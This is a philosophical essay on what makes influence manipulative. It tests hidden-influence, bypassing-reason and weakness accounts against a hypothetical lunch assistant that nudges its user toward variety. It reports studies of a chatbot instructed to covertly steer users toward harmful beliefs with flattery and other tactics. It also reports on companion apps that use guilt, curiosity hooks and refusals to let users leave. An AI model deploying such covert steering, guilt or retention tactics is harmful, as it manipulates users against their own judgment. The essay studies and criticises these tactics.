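Some influences seem manipulative even though nothing about them is hidden. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone conceals nothing, and neither do friends who press someone to smoke. Requiring only that the intention be hidden doesn't solve the problem, because the parent knows exactly what the teenager wants. Whitfield answers that manipulators need only be able to plausibly deny their intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that nagging depends on this, and it is hard to see what the teenager could plausibly deny.

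Susser and colleagues reply that an open guilt trip is usually a covert one that failed. They add that someone who often tries this may deserve to be called manipulative, but hasn't manipulated a target who sees what is happening. The first claim is plausible for guilt, which works better when the target mistakes it for their own conscience, but less so for nagging, which has to be noticed to work.

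The other reply is that an open influence is coercion if the target can't resist it, and if the target could have resisted and didn't, they simply acted on a bad reason. An example from Moti Gorin challenges this. An employee openly tries to get a co-worker, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse so that the employee can beat them to a promotion. If the co-worker can't resist, Susser and colleagues have to call this coercion. Yet they describe coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable option, and here nobody made a threat and staying sober was an acceptable option. The reply protects their definition of manipulation by applying the word "coercion" to a case that doesn't fit their own description of it.

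They could instead concede that such conduct is wrong for other reasons and that it matters little whether we call it manipulation. That would be enough to judge Ines's assistant, as long as nobody assumes that open influence must be acceptable. B passes most of this test but may still be bad because of the pressure it puts on her. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, ask whether online manipulation has to be opaque at all, and they list opacity among the "aggravating factors" of manipulative technology. Treating secrecy as something that worsens manipulation but isn't essential to it avoids the problem with nagging, though it leaves open what manipulation is.

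The account also risks counting harmless influences as manipulation because they go unnoticed. For example, a designer picks a typeface that is easy to read, and readers get further down the page without knowing why. Susser and colleagues can exclude this case because the designer isn't trying to hide the choice and wouldn't mind if readers noticed it.

Tact is harder to set aside. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen (2025) discusses the non-rational ways people calm one another's insecurities so that a conversation can go smoothly. This often works only if the other person doesn't notice, and the tactful person knows that. Cohen accepts that this is manipulation and concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation always does some harm, though a greater benefit can sometimes justify it, but it is hard to say what harm ordinary tact does. An assistant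 that quietly avoids mentioning the restaurant where Ines had a miserable first date would probably fail a test for hidden influence, yet few people would want it changed.

### When people are told

Susser and colleagues argue that hidden influence reduces people's autonomy, their ability to make decisions they can recognise as their own. Klenk and Hancock (2019) replied in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that this loss has to be shown by empirical testing. Autonomy is hard to measure directly. It is easier to measure whether an influence weakens once people know about it, and Strudler's condition also depends on whether it does.

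Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, ran such a test with 488 people in the United States. Each participant sought advice on a chosen topic from a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to steer them towards something harmful without revealing that it had an agenda. Someone who asked about managing money, for example, might be steered towards high-risk decisions. The chatbot could use 17 tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority. Participants rated how true they thought a related statement was, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging seven to ten messages with the chatbot.

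An interface called DISARM exposed the chatbot's tactics to 238 of the participants. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked every reply that used a tactic, and participants could click on the reply to see the phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might be influencing them and the hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 participants talked to the same chatbot without DISARM.

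| | No disclosure | DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the chatbot's aim, in points | 15.30 | 3.30 |
| Average rise in confidence, in points | 11.15 | 10.73 |
| Rating of the advice as biased, out of 7 | 4.30 | 5.55 |

Disclosure removed 78% of the shift. The two averages lay half a standard deviation apart (d = 0.50). Smith and colleagues had planned for a smaller effect, based on a 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains that pooled studies of warning people about persuasion or preparing them for it and found effects of about 0.35 to 0.43. The shift that remained under DISARM is small but probably not zero, since its standard error is 1.46. Participants' confidence in their beliefs rose by about the same amount whether or not anyone had warned them, so if Ines felt sure about her lunch, that would be poor evidence that nobody had steered her.

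By Strudler's standard, most of this chatbot's influence depended on people not knowing. It is doubtful how far this result applies to the lunch example. Besides disclosing a fact, DISARM called the chatbot manipulative and explained its tactics one by one, and some participants may have reported less change because they didn't want to look gullible. Smith and colleagues tested all of this together, so they cannot say which part produced the effect. Their chatbot also had a harmful aim. If Ines learned that her assistant wanted her to try more restaurants, she might not mind and carry on as before, and a small effect of disclosure would then mean something different from a small effect in the experiment.

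Smith and colleagues conclude that knowing about the influence didn't always lead people to resist it. They classified all 1,927 messages from the participants who had DISARM and found no pushback in 40.5%. Fewer than 5% confronted the chatbot about its motives. Both figures include messages sent before the first notice appeared, so pushback was probably more common once people had been warned. Participants who resisted less in their messages tended to shift further towards the chatbot's aim, but the correlation was modest (0.28), and people who are easily persuaded may argue less.

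Disclosure can even backfire. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave biased advice too much weight after a disclosure, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. This could happen to Ines. If the assistant tells her it wants her to branch out, she may feel that ordering the soup would disappoint it, and go to the Korean place to avoid seeming stuck in her ways.

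Disclosure also has to be accurate, which is hard to check from the outside. DISARM's interface could name the tactics because it drew on a plan in which the chatbot wrote down its tactic and aim before each reply. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An automated classifier hardly agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). Ines also has only the text, so an auditor with access to the assistant's objective and records can establish much better than she can whether the reason given in case C is the real one.

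Finally, suppose the assistant in case A adds a line above the list explaining that it put Ines's usual place at the bottom so that she would see the others first. The reordering is then no longer hidden on any of the versions above. If Ines keeps choosing whatever is at the top, it may be because she likes the arrangement, or because at half past twelve she is too hungry to scroll. The line would be the same in both cases, so a judge could not tell from it whether she had thought about her choice at all.

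## Does it bypass or impair reasoning?

Suppose Ines reads the line about the reordered list, understands it, and still taps whatever is at the top. The assistant has hidden nothing from her, but something may still be wrong with how she chose. On the *bypassing-reason account*, an influence manipulates her if it goes around or impairs her capacity to respond to reasons. A reason here is a fact that counts for or against doing something, such as a short queue at the Korean place.

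Writers on manipulation use "bypassing" in at least three senses. An influence may move Ines without any deliberation on her part, add something other than a reason to her deliberation, or make her respond less well to the reasons she has. People often treat these as the same, although they lead to different conclusions about the reordered list.

### Skipping deliberation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of literally bypassing reasoning: subliminal advertising as people commonly imagine it, where a "Drink Coke" message that nobody notices changes what viewers do. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly does far less. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) takes purer cases from other philosophers. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who can control someone else's choices by controlling that person's brain. Alfred Mele imagined a dean who hires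 psychologists to brainwash an academic into working harder.

These are clear cases of manipulation, but a definition based on them would exclude most others. When Irving nags Tonya or makes her feel guilty, she still thinks about what to do. Gorin's counterexample is a candidate for president who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture at his rallies to win over religious conservatives. The trick depends on the voters' reasoning, because they have to infer that he is like them and treat that as a reason to vote for him.

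None of the assistant's five pushes bypasses deliberation in this sense. Even in case A, Ines reads some names and picks one. If only bypassing reason altogether counted as manipulation, almost nothing an app can do would qualify.

### Adding something other than reasons

Joseph Raz's description of manipulation is looser. He contrasts it with coercion, which interferes with a person's options, and writes that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". If he is right, widening someone's options doesn't rule out manipulating them, since the assistant could give Ines a fifth lunch place and still pervert how she chooses among the five.

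One way to spell this out is to count any non-rational influence on deliberation as manipulation. The reordered list is then manipulative, since a restaurant's position on a screen is not evidence about its food. But so are many things that few people object to. Graphic pictures of what smoking does may teach a smoker nothing new and work entirely through disgust or fear. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks the listener to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end. A candidate who dresses up for an interview would also be a manipulator, and so, presumably, would a restaurant that put a photograph of its noodles next to its name.

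One repair is to count emotions as part of reason. Fear is a sensible response to lung cancer, so a picture that frightens a smoker might be rational persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we would then have to say which appeals to emotion are manipulative, which is nearly the question we started with.

### Making her respond worse

The third claim is about the effect on the person's reasoning. Jason Hanna (2015) suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that affect someone's deliberation "for the worse". On this view, the smoking picture is acceptable if smokers deliberate no worse after seeing it. Gorin (2018) proposes that a manipulator influences people by a process that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and adds that the target's rationality may be untouched. Massimo Renzo (2025) writes that manipulators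 intentionally interfere with a person's efforts to respond adequately to reasons, so that the person falls short, and that they use the person's rational faculties to do this.

On Renzo's view, a person can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. So Ines could have the best lunch of her week and still have a complaint if she chose the place only because its name was at the top. His view also condemns manipulation for a person's own good when it gets in the way of their reasons.

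These definitions all require intention, which is a problem for software. A more basic difficulty is that someone has to decide which reasons count, and philosophers distinguish many kinds, including the reasons a person believes they have, the reasons they actually have, moral reasons and prudential reasons. Gorin's 2014 paper shows that the choice matters a great deal.

In one of Gorin's cases, a ninety-year-old patient, Ms. Jackson, wants every treatment that might extend her life or improve her health. Her doctor thinks one expensive treatment is futile for her. He truthfully tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it but leaves out that 90% do, expecting her to refuse it, and she does. Judged by her own aims, his framing made her reasoning worse. Gorin then imagines a patient whose severe depression makes it hard to reach a decision that fits their considered judgment. The doctor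 uses the same framing to get them to that decision. Judged by the patient's aims, the framing has helped.

In another case, James stands to inherit from his cousin Jacques, who firmly believes life would not be worth living without God. James presents him with the strongest arguments he can find against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself. Given what he believed, his reasoning was faultless. Gorin concludes that someone can manipulate another person using only good reasons or sound arguments. A defender of the impairment view could answer that Jacques had real reasons to live, whatever he believed about God, and that James led him away from them. However, anyone who says this claims to know Jacques's reasons better than Jacques did.

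That claim is plausible when a life is at stake, but it is dangerous when the assistant is motivated by empowerment. If the reasons that count include whatever is good for people in general, the assistant's designers can say that variety is good for people, and every push toward variety would then count as improving Ines's response to her reasons. But the assistant is supposed to have no view about what she should want. So the judge should go by the reasons Ines has, given what she cares about and the facts of her situation. This standard will miss some cases like James's, which only a judge who also asks about hidden motives will catch.

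### Whether nudges give reasons

Critics of nudging say that defaults, framing and list order bypass a person's reasoning because they work on automatic mental processes, which are fast, effortless and mostly unconscious. Grundmann (2021), in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, explains this in terms of heuristics, mental shortcuts that respond to cues. For example, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. That often works, but ease of recall isn't a premise from which anyone could infer a frequency.

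Neil Levy disagrees, arguing in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) that most nudges give reasons to mental mechanisms whose function is to respond to them. His hardest case is the order of names on a ballot. Candidates at the top get a small advantage, and one estimate puts Australia's "donkey vote", cast by people who number the candidates from top to bottom, at 0.7% of the total. Levy thinks the advantage probably arises because voters treat the top place as an implicit recommendation, and following recommendations is often rational. The effect is strongest among voters who know little about the candidates, and these voters have the most reason to rely on advice. Australian officials draw the order by lot, so the top place isn't a recommendation there, and the mechanism is working properly on a bad input.

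Levy explains framing in the same way. A doctor who mentions the survival rate is hinting that the operation is a good idea, so a patient who takes the hint isn't being inconsistent.

Levy also reinterprets an experiment by Scott Aberegg, Edward Haponik and Peter Terry (2005). Of the lung specialists who had to decide whether a patient needed a CT scan, 54% ordered one. Of other specialists told that a scan was already on order, 71% let it go ahead. Aberegg and colleagues attributed the difference to bias, because they thought the decision should depend only on clinical information. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is also evidence. Both explanations predict the same gap, so the experiment can't show which is right.

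Grundmann suggests a way to tell whether a nudge works as an implicit recommendation or by making an option easier to choose. Suppose a supermarket tells its customers that it has put products on the shelves at random. Customers can no longer take eye-level placement as a recommendation, but he thinks they would still slightly prefer the products there because those products are easier to reach. This is a thought experiment, so the result is only what Grundmann expects. He adds that an implicit recommendation is only weak evidence, while defaults have large effects. Politicians and doctors have for years openly asked people to donate their organs, but donor rates still depend heavily on whether people have to opt in or opt out.

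A meta-analysis that Grundmann cites found that implicit recommendation and status quo bias were the two dominant mechanisms behind default effects. He calls his own conclusion tentative. Psychologists also disagree about the theory of how the mind works that underlies the critics' argument. In *Nudges for Thinkers*, Aba Szollosi, Nathan Wang-Ly and Ben Newell criticise the theory that nudges work because people avoid mental effort and have two separate kinds of thinking. We can safely conclude only that some nudges work partly by seeming to give advice, and that how much of the effect this explains varies from one nudge to another.

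Yashar Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, accepts that nudges work mainly through shallow thinking and asks whether the person stays free. He defines a nudge as an influence that preserves the person's options and is easy to resist, meaning they could easily do otherwise if they wanted to. *Shifting the concept of nudge* adds that we have to judge this from the person's own perspective. The reordered list does well by this test, since Ines can scroll down and order her soup whenever she wants it.

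How easily someone can resist a nudge matters, but it is a poor test for manipulation. If the assistant falsely told Ines that the soup place had closed for the day, she could still easily avoid the Korean place if she didn't want to go there, so the lie would pass the test. The test also assumes that her wants stay fixed. If a "rut" message changes what she wants, it is no longer clear what she would be resisting, and an assistant could pass every time this way.

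### Some place has to be first

Jones's bump in the crowded subway car showed that unavoidable influence doesn't excuse deliberate influence, but Levy makes a stronger version of the argument from unavoidability. He argues that if people's surroundings already give them bad cues, leaving those surroundings alone also undermines their autonomy, and we may even have an obligation to nudge. Victor Kumar has objected that a nudge may introduce a new influence, and that intentional steering is morally different from accidental steering. Levy answers that a person steered by accidental features of her surroundings isn't governing herself either. He is right about what Ines loses, but his answer doesn't settle what Jones may do, which is the question in the subway example.

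The argument has some force in Ines's case. If the app used to sort the list by how often she visits each place, the soup place came first every day and the list reinforced her habit, so leaving the order alone wouldn't have been neutral. But the argument shows only that some place must come first, not that the app must choose it because she seldom goes there. The app could sort by distance and say so, or let her choose the order, and then the top position would no longer suggest that the assistant thinks this lunch would suit her best. The argument doesn't help with case B, since nobody has to send messages about ruts.

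### What the top of the list tells Ines

If Levy is right about how lists work, Ines treats an option's position at the top as a sign that it suits her. Whether the position is such a sign depends on how the assistant made the list.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a certain place would suit her better today than the soup. One assistant ranks places by how well they suit her. It puts this place first 80% of the time when the place would suit her better and 20% of the time when it wouldn't. Seeing it at the top should raise her estimate from 20% to 50%, because the two possibilities are now equally likely (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8 × 0.2). Another assistant maximises effective empowerment and puts the place first because she rarely goes there. It would do this whether or not the place suited her today, so her estimate should stay at 20%. If she can't tell the two assistants apart, she may act on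 an estimate of 50% when it should be 20%.

The real figure may be even lower. The proof that links effective empowerment to people's interests assumes that people pick better actions more often than worse ones. If that is true of Ines, the places she seldom visits are mostly the ones she likes less, and a list that puts them first roughly reverses her own ranking.

Levy accepts that a nudge can present bad reasons, and that it then undermines autonomy as a lie or a bad argument does. So even on the view most favourable to nudges, case A is close to telling Ines something false. If Grundmann is right, she may pick the top place merely because it takes less effort, without learning anything about the lunch. The judge can see a problem with the list without settling the dispute.

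An exception is when Ines doesn't care where she eats, because then saving herself some scrolling is a good reason to take the top place. But people without a firm preference are also probably easy to steer. *Nudging to donate organs* sets out one explanation of why organ donation defaults work, which is that people with incomplete preferences go along with whatever they think the experts recommend. So Ines may trust the list most on the days when it does her least harm.

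The assistant's best defence is that there was no reasoning to impair. If Ines goes to the soup place without thinking, the new order has replaced one unthinking choice with another. Hanna's phrase "for the worse" requires a comparison, and the fair comparison is with how Ines actually chooses. Dowding and Oprea argue in *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy* (2024) that many philosophical accounts overlook how far real people fall short of the rational ideal. Comparing Ines with a perfectly rational eater would make the same mistake.

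However, Levy's argument weakens this defence. If automatic processes can respond to reasons, Ines's habit may do so too. He cites a 1991 experiment by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler in which people's judgements of jams matched experts' less closely when they thought about their reasons, and a 2003 study by Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab in which expert handball players chose worse options when they had more time. The assistant therefore can't assume that Ines's habit is mindless because she no longer thinks about it, and it can't tell from a record of where she ate, though results like these don't prove that the habit is wise.

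### When novelty is a reason

Sometimes a place being new to someone is a good reason to go there. Suppose Ines has just moved to the area and knows only one lunch place, a soup shop she would rate 7 out of 10. She has heard of another place and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is a 9 and an 80% chance that it is a 5. Her expected rating for lunch there is 5.8, so she gives up 1.2 points on average by trying it once. But if it turns out to be a 9, she gains 2 points at every later lunch, an expected gain of 0.4 points per lunch. The new place is worth trying if she expects to have more than three later lunches in the area.

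An assistant that put this place first and told her why would be giving her a reason she actually has. Levy uses the term "nudge to reason" for a nudge that makes people more responsive to genuine evidence. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, he concedes that critics may still object to how such nudges work, for instance when someone chooses the source of a message to suit the audience's prejudices. A short note such as "you haven't tried this one" doesn't appeal to prejudice in that way.

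In the original example, Ines is in a different position. If she buys lunch on 240 days a year and goes to each of the three other places 5% of the time, she has been to each about twelve times in the past year. She would learn very little from another visit unless the menu or her tastes had changed. Only the fifth place is new to her, and only until she has tried it a few times.

Effective empowerment does not capture this difference. It rises in the same way whether she goes more often to a place she has never tried or to one she has tried twelve times and found dull. When she has learned what she likes and settles down, her score falls, and the assistant has a reason to start pushing again, even though she has learned enough that she no longer has a reason to explore. A judge can check for this by looking at whether the assistant makes suggestions less often as she gets to know the neighbourhood.

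### Checking the reason

The judge can begin by writing down, in one sentence, the reason the push suggests to Ines. For the reordered list, that might be something like "this is a good lunch for you today". The "rut" messages suggest that eating at the same place is a kind of failure, and the streak suggests that she will lose something if she stops. If no sentence seems right because the push only makes one option easier to tap, it has given her no reason beyond a little saved effort.

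The judge next checks whether the sentence is true and whether it matters to Ines, and may have to ask her. A short queue is a reason for her if the queue really is short and she is in a hurry. Eating the same soup every day is a rut only if she would like more variety. If she goes because a friend eats there, the message presents something she values as a fault.

Finally, the judge should ask whether Ines could weigh the reason against the others. Even a true reason can fail this test. The place at the top may be good, but Ines can't tell from its position whether the assistant put it there for its food, price or novelty, so she can't compare that advantage with the soup. Timing matters too, because people rely more on mental shortcuts when they are tired or distracted. Someone bored with soup might have a real reason to respond to the "rut" messages, but six in one morning could leave her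 thinking about little else.

Philosophers can disagree about Case C even when it passes all these checks. Suppose the queue is short, Ines cares about queues, and she has time to decide. Hanna would find no manipulation, since the message doesn't make Ines's deliberation worse. On Gorin's 2018 definition, the message may still be manipulative, because the short queue isn't why the assistant sent it.

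## Does it exploit a weakness?

So far, Case B looks less manipulative than most people would expect. Ines can see the streak, she can probably work out what it is for, and nothing stops her from ordering soup. The natural complaint is that the assistant is exploiting a weakness. On the *weakness account*, manipulation works by exploiting a vulnerability or inducing a mistake, through trickery or pressure.

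### Trickery, pressure and mistakes

In 1978 Joel Rudinow proposed that manipulators work by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. In one of his examples, which Barnhill retells in *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a man is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife, who wants him at home, starts to seduce him. He accuses her of manipulating him, and she admits it at once. She hasn't lied or hidden anything, so Rudinow needs the weakness clause to explain why this is manipulation. He also holds that pressure is manipulative only if it targets a weakness that the manipulator thinks will leave the person unable to resist.

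Faden, Beauchamp and King, who gave the example of the intimidating physician, treat pressure itself as the mark of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers who take this view think such pressure is enough for manipulation but don't claim that all manipulation involves it.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes belief, desire and emotion as three levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person away from these ideals. For example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks so that her sympathy will make his preference count for more than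 it should. He isn't trying to inform her, because she already knows what he wants.

Noggle's later Mistake Account (2025) is meant to explain why sulking and lying are both manipulation. On this account, both lead a person into a mistake. Trickery, such as lying, gives them a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure, such as sulking, gets them to act against their own better judgment, which philosophers call weakness of will or akrasia. Shlomo Cohen doubts that pressure works this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the point open.

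Suppose the assistant nags Ines with six messages every morning until she goes somewhere new. If she only slightly prefers her usual soup, going elsewhere once to get some peace is quite sensible. She has made no mistake, but she still has a complaint, because the assistant has made her routine more unpleasant to keep. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) calls this sort of influence situational manipulation and illustrates it with another of Rudinow's cases. A psychiatric clinic refuses to admit a man called Smith, so he makes a scene on top of a water tower. The police bring him back and the clinic has to take him. Smith tricks the police, but he gets his way with the admitting officer by changing the officer's situation. A judge who looks only for mistakes would miss the problem with the six messages, so it is worth recording separately how unpleasant it is for Ines to ignore a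 push.

On Noggle's 1996 account, the ideal settings are whatever the influencer thinks ideal for the other person, just as whether someone is lying depends on what they believe. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is then not manipulating anyone, though he is doing something at least as bad. By the same reasoning, designers who sincerely think routine is a failing could send Ines "rut" messages all day without manipulating her. Noggle chose this standard mainly because he thinks people should be able to tell whether they are acting manipulatively. But a judge can ask Ines what she thinks ideal, so the verdicts below use her standards.

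### The mistake behind each lever

| Lever | What the assistant might send | Mistake it would induce | When there is no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | "Same again?" | Dissatisfaction with a lunch she likes | She was already tired of soup |
| Fear of missing out | "Last chance today" | Believing the chance is rarer than it is | The offer does end today and she would want it |
| Guilt about routine | "You never give the others a chance" | Guilt when she has wronged nobody | Hard to imagine |
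| Social comparison | "Your colleagues tried six places this month" | Caring more about how she compares than she thinks she should | She takes it as a tip about food |
| Streaks and points | "Day 11, don't lose it now" | Protecting a number when she thinks soup is the better choice | She enjoys the game, or the points buy something |

Guilt is the clearest case. Barnhill compares two stories about a father, Mike, and his daughter, Janice. In the first, Mike thinks Janice's holiday in Brazil is a waste of money, but he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In the second, Janice has embezzled money, and Mike keeps telling her that it was wrong until guilt makes her return it. Mike persistently makes her feel guilty in both stories, but only the first is manipulation, because going on holiday doesn't warrant that much guilt. Ines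 has even less to feel guilty about. If she had resolved to eat a more varied diet, it might make sense for her to feel some disappointment in herself, but not guilt.

Boredom is harder to judge because the messages can create the desire that makes it appropriate. On Noggle's view, a negative emotion fits when a person wants something and believes they don't have it, so boredom with the soup fits only if Ines wants variety. A month of "Same again?" might make her want it. Her boredom would then fit, and someone who looked only at her current desires would see nothing wrong. Anyone judging the messages has to ask what she wanted before they began, and whether anything besides the messages has given her a reason to want something else.

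A social comparison can be true but irrelevant. Ines's colleagues may really have tried six places, but they may also have joined the company last month, which would make the comparison irrelevant. Drawing attention to irrelevant truths is one of the ways Iago manipulates Othello.

Streaks and points resemble conditioning. According to a story that Noggle repeats, the students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner paid attention to him only when he moved towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. He had acquired a desire that none of his beliefs supported. But Noggle thinks that using conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own beliefs is therapy. So if Ines has told the assistant that she wants to be more adventurous but keeps losing her nerve at lunchtime, the streak helps her do what she thinks best. If she is content with her soup, the same streak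 gets her to act against her judgment. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment would start the streak in either case.

### Excitement about somewhere new

Suppose the announcement of the fifth place excites Ines, and she goes only because it is new. Barnhill's cookie examples help judge whether she was manipulated. A bakery that puts a fresh batch in an open window isn't manipulating passers-by, because a good smell is an acceptable reason to buy a cookie. But someone who bakes cookies before a house viewing is manipulating the buyers, because the smell is a poor reason to buy a house.

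Choosing lunch is much more like choosing a cookie than choosing a house. Curiosity is reason enough for Ines to try a place, since she risks only one meal. Her excitement would be a mistake if it rested on a false belief, for instance if the assistant presented a place she went to a dozen times last year as a discovery. It would be out of proportion if it made her forget something she cares about, such as the friend waiting to eat with her. Otherwise the feeling is merely new. The same excitement about an unfamiliar employer deserves more suspicion, because choosing a job is more like choosing a house.

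### A push that does her good

Barnhill uses invented stories about George W. Bush to argue that Noggle's account counts too much as manipulation. In one, Dick Cheney flatters Bush's image of himself as a tough man to get him to approve torture and invade Iraq. In another, Karl Rove tells Bush that decisions that look tough will get him re-elected. Invading a country to win an election is grossly self-interested, and in the story Rove knows it, so on Noggle's account Rove is manipulating Bush. Barnhill says Rove is only giving advice. She adds the condition that the person must fall short of the ideal in a way that typically doesn't serve their self-interest, or probably won't in the circumstances.

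The two accounts can therefore differ about Ines. Suppose she eats soup on Thursdays to keep a lonely friend company. The assistant tells her, truthfully, that another place is cheaper and that people who could help her career eat there. It repeats this until she thinks mostly about the money and the contacts, and she stops going on Thursdays, although she believes the friend matters more. She is better off by most measures. With her own standards as the ideal, the assistant manipulated her on Noggle's account, but not on Barnhill's, because putting oneself first is usually in one's interest.

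Barnhill's verdict is defensible for an open appeal to self-interest, which many people would call temptation. But her condition needs careful handling with an empowerment-motivated assistant, because curiosity, flexibility and new skills generally serve people well, and designers could claim that nearly every option-widening nudge is exempt. Whether that claim succeeds depends on how they describe the nudge. If an assistant uses groundless guilt to get someone to try new places, designers could say that trying new places typically serves a person's interest. But Barnhill's condition concerns the way in which the person falls short, which here is giving in to groundless guilt, and that typically does not serve their interest.

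One of Barnhill's own cases supports this reading. A patient stubbornly refuses his heart medicine until a nurse flirtatiously asks whether he is going to make her beg. He smiles and takes it. Barnhill calls this manipulation even though the medicine is good for him. So Ines's enjoyment of the Korean place wouldn't show that guilt was an acceptable way to get her there. Whether the benefit could excuse it is a separate question.

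### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

The best evidence on tactics of this kind comes from apps that offer an AI friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six of them. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six types, including guilt, hints at something the user would miss, and refusals to let the user go.

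By this coding, 374 of 1,000 replies from the five apps built mainly for companionship were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none in 200 replies. The paper's abstract reports 37% of 1,200 real farewells, but the rate across all 1,200 is 31%, and the farewells came from simulated users of real apps. Some of the companions were also popular characters on platforms where users create them, so one that grabbed the user's arm may have been staying in role.

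De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral reply or one modelled on the types from the apps, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate study, in which 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

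| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

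All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. After "one more thing", the number of messages rose by more than 14 times the neutral figure, but people stayed only an extra minute and twenty seconds. Part of the rise came from people having to ask what the thing was if they wanted to know. The researchers also told these people to say goodbye, so the experiment doesn't show how well the replies hold someone who needs to leave.

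Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt when the reply came. Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the "one more thing" hook, while enjoyment and guilt accounted for none of it. Anger went with more messages and words but not more time, because people stayed to tell the chatbot off. People gave these ratings after deciding whether to stay, so some may have inferred their curiosity from having stayed. A further experiment with 1,160 people found the same pattern, and the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Curiosity was 15 to 18 points higher after the hook than after a neutral goodbye, and enjoyment was about the same.

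Curiosity is usually a strength, but here it kept people talking without making them enjoy the conversation more. Ines's assistant could use it by telling her that something has opened round the corner and making her tap to find out what. Leaving out the name would give her no extra reason to go and would serve only to make her tap. In Case E, as described, the assistant names the place.

The result for guilt is less reassuring than it looks, because people had known the chatbot for only fifteen minutes and real users can be far more attached. The Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) reports De Freitas's earlier finding that about half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions. The experiment also tested guilt about abandoning the chatbot, whereas a "rut" message makes Ines feel bad about herself, which it didn't test.

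People who read the exchanges rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one. But the reply that held participants longest made readers no more inclined to leave the app or complain about it. A company that relies on complaints and cancellations to find manipulative messages would probably miss the one that holds people longest.

These figures can't be applied to streaks and points. De Freitas and colleagues distinguish the farewells from reward loops, and a counter that grows every day may affect people quite differently from one remark at the end of a chat. Their question about enjoyment would still be useful to ask Ines, because it helps show whether she likes the game or only dreads losing her place in it.

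### Everyone has weaknesses

The usual objection to the weakness account is that it condemns too much. Almost anything that motivates people touches on their vanity, fear, curiosity or need to be liked, so if playing on these traits is manipulation, almost all encouragement is manipulative. A charity appeal relies on pity, and even the cooking lessons in case D may depend on Ines's pride in serving a dish to her friends.

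Noggle replies that whether a push is manipulative depends on its direction. Someone who describes starving children vividly, so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves, uses emotion to bring the listener closer to the ideal. He calls this "non-rational counselling". The same description would be manipulative if the speaker wanted pity to crowd out something more important. This answers the objection only for people who agree on how much weight the suffering deserves. The question is easier for Ines's lunch, because she is the authority on how much variety she wants.

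Barnhill adds the idea of a contextual weakness, a trait that normally serves a person well but works against them in a particular situation. In one of her examples, a member of Congress buries the public in acronyms and programme names and then holds up an alarming chart. The wish to make sense of a confusing subject is a good one, but the speaker uses it to lead people to her conclusion. Similarly, the wish to finish what they have started gets people through degrees and marathons, but a streak can turn it against someone who would rather do something else. So the judge need only ask whether the assistant set up, or waited for, a situation in which an ordinary trait would work against Ines, not whether she has a weak character.

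Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, would accept much of the objection, since he thinks manipulation is common and often harmless. He treats it as a cluster concept, meaning that it has several criteria and no single one is required in every case. The cases are united by the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the features that make the metaphor apt include getting into someone's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, being opaque, having effects the person doesn't want, and departing from what people expect in the situation. Case B has several of these, since few people expect a lunch app to comment on their character. Case E has hardly any unless the news is selective. This approach gives only degrees of resemblance, and a judge may need a yes or no.

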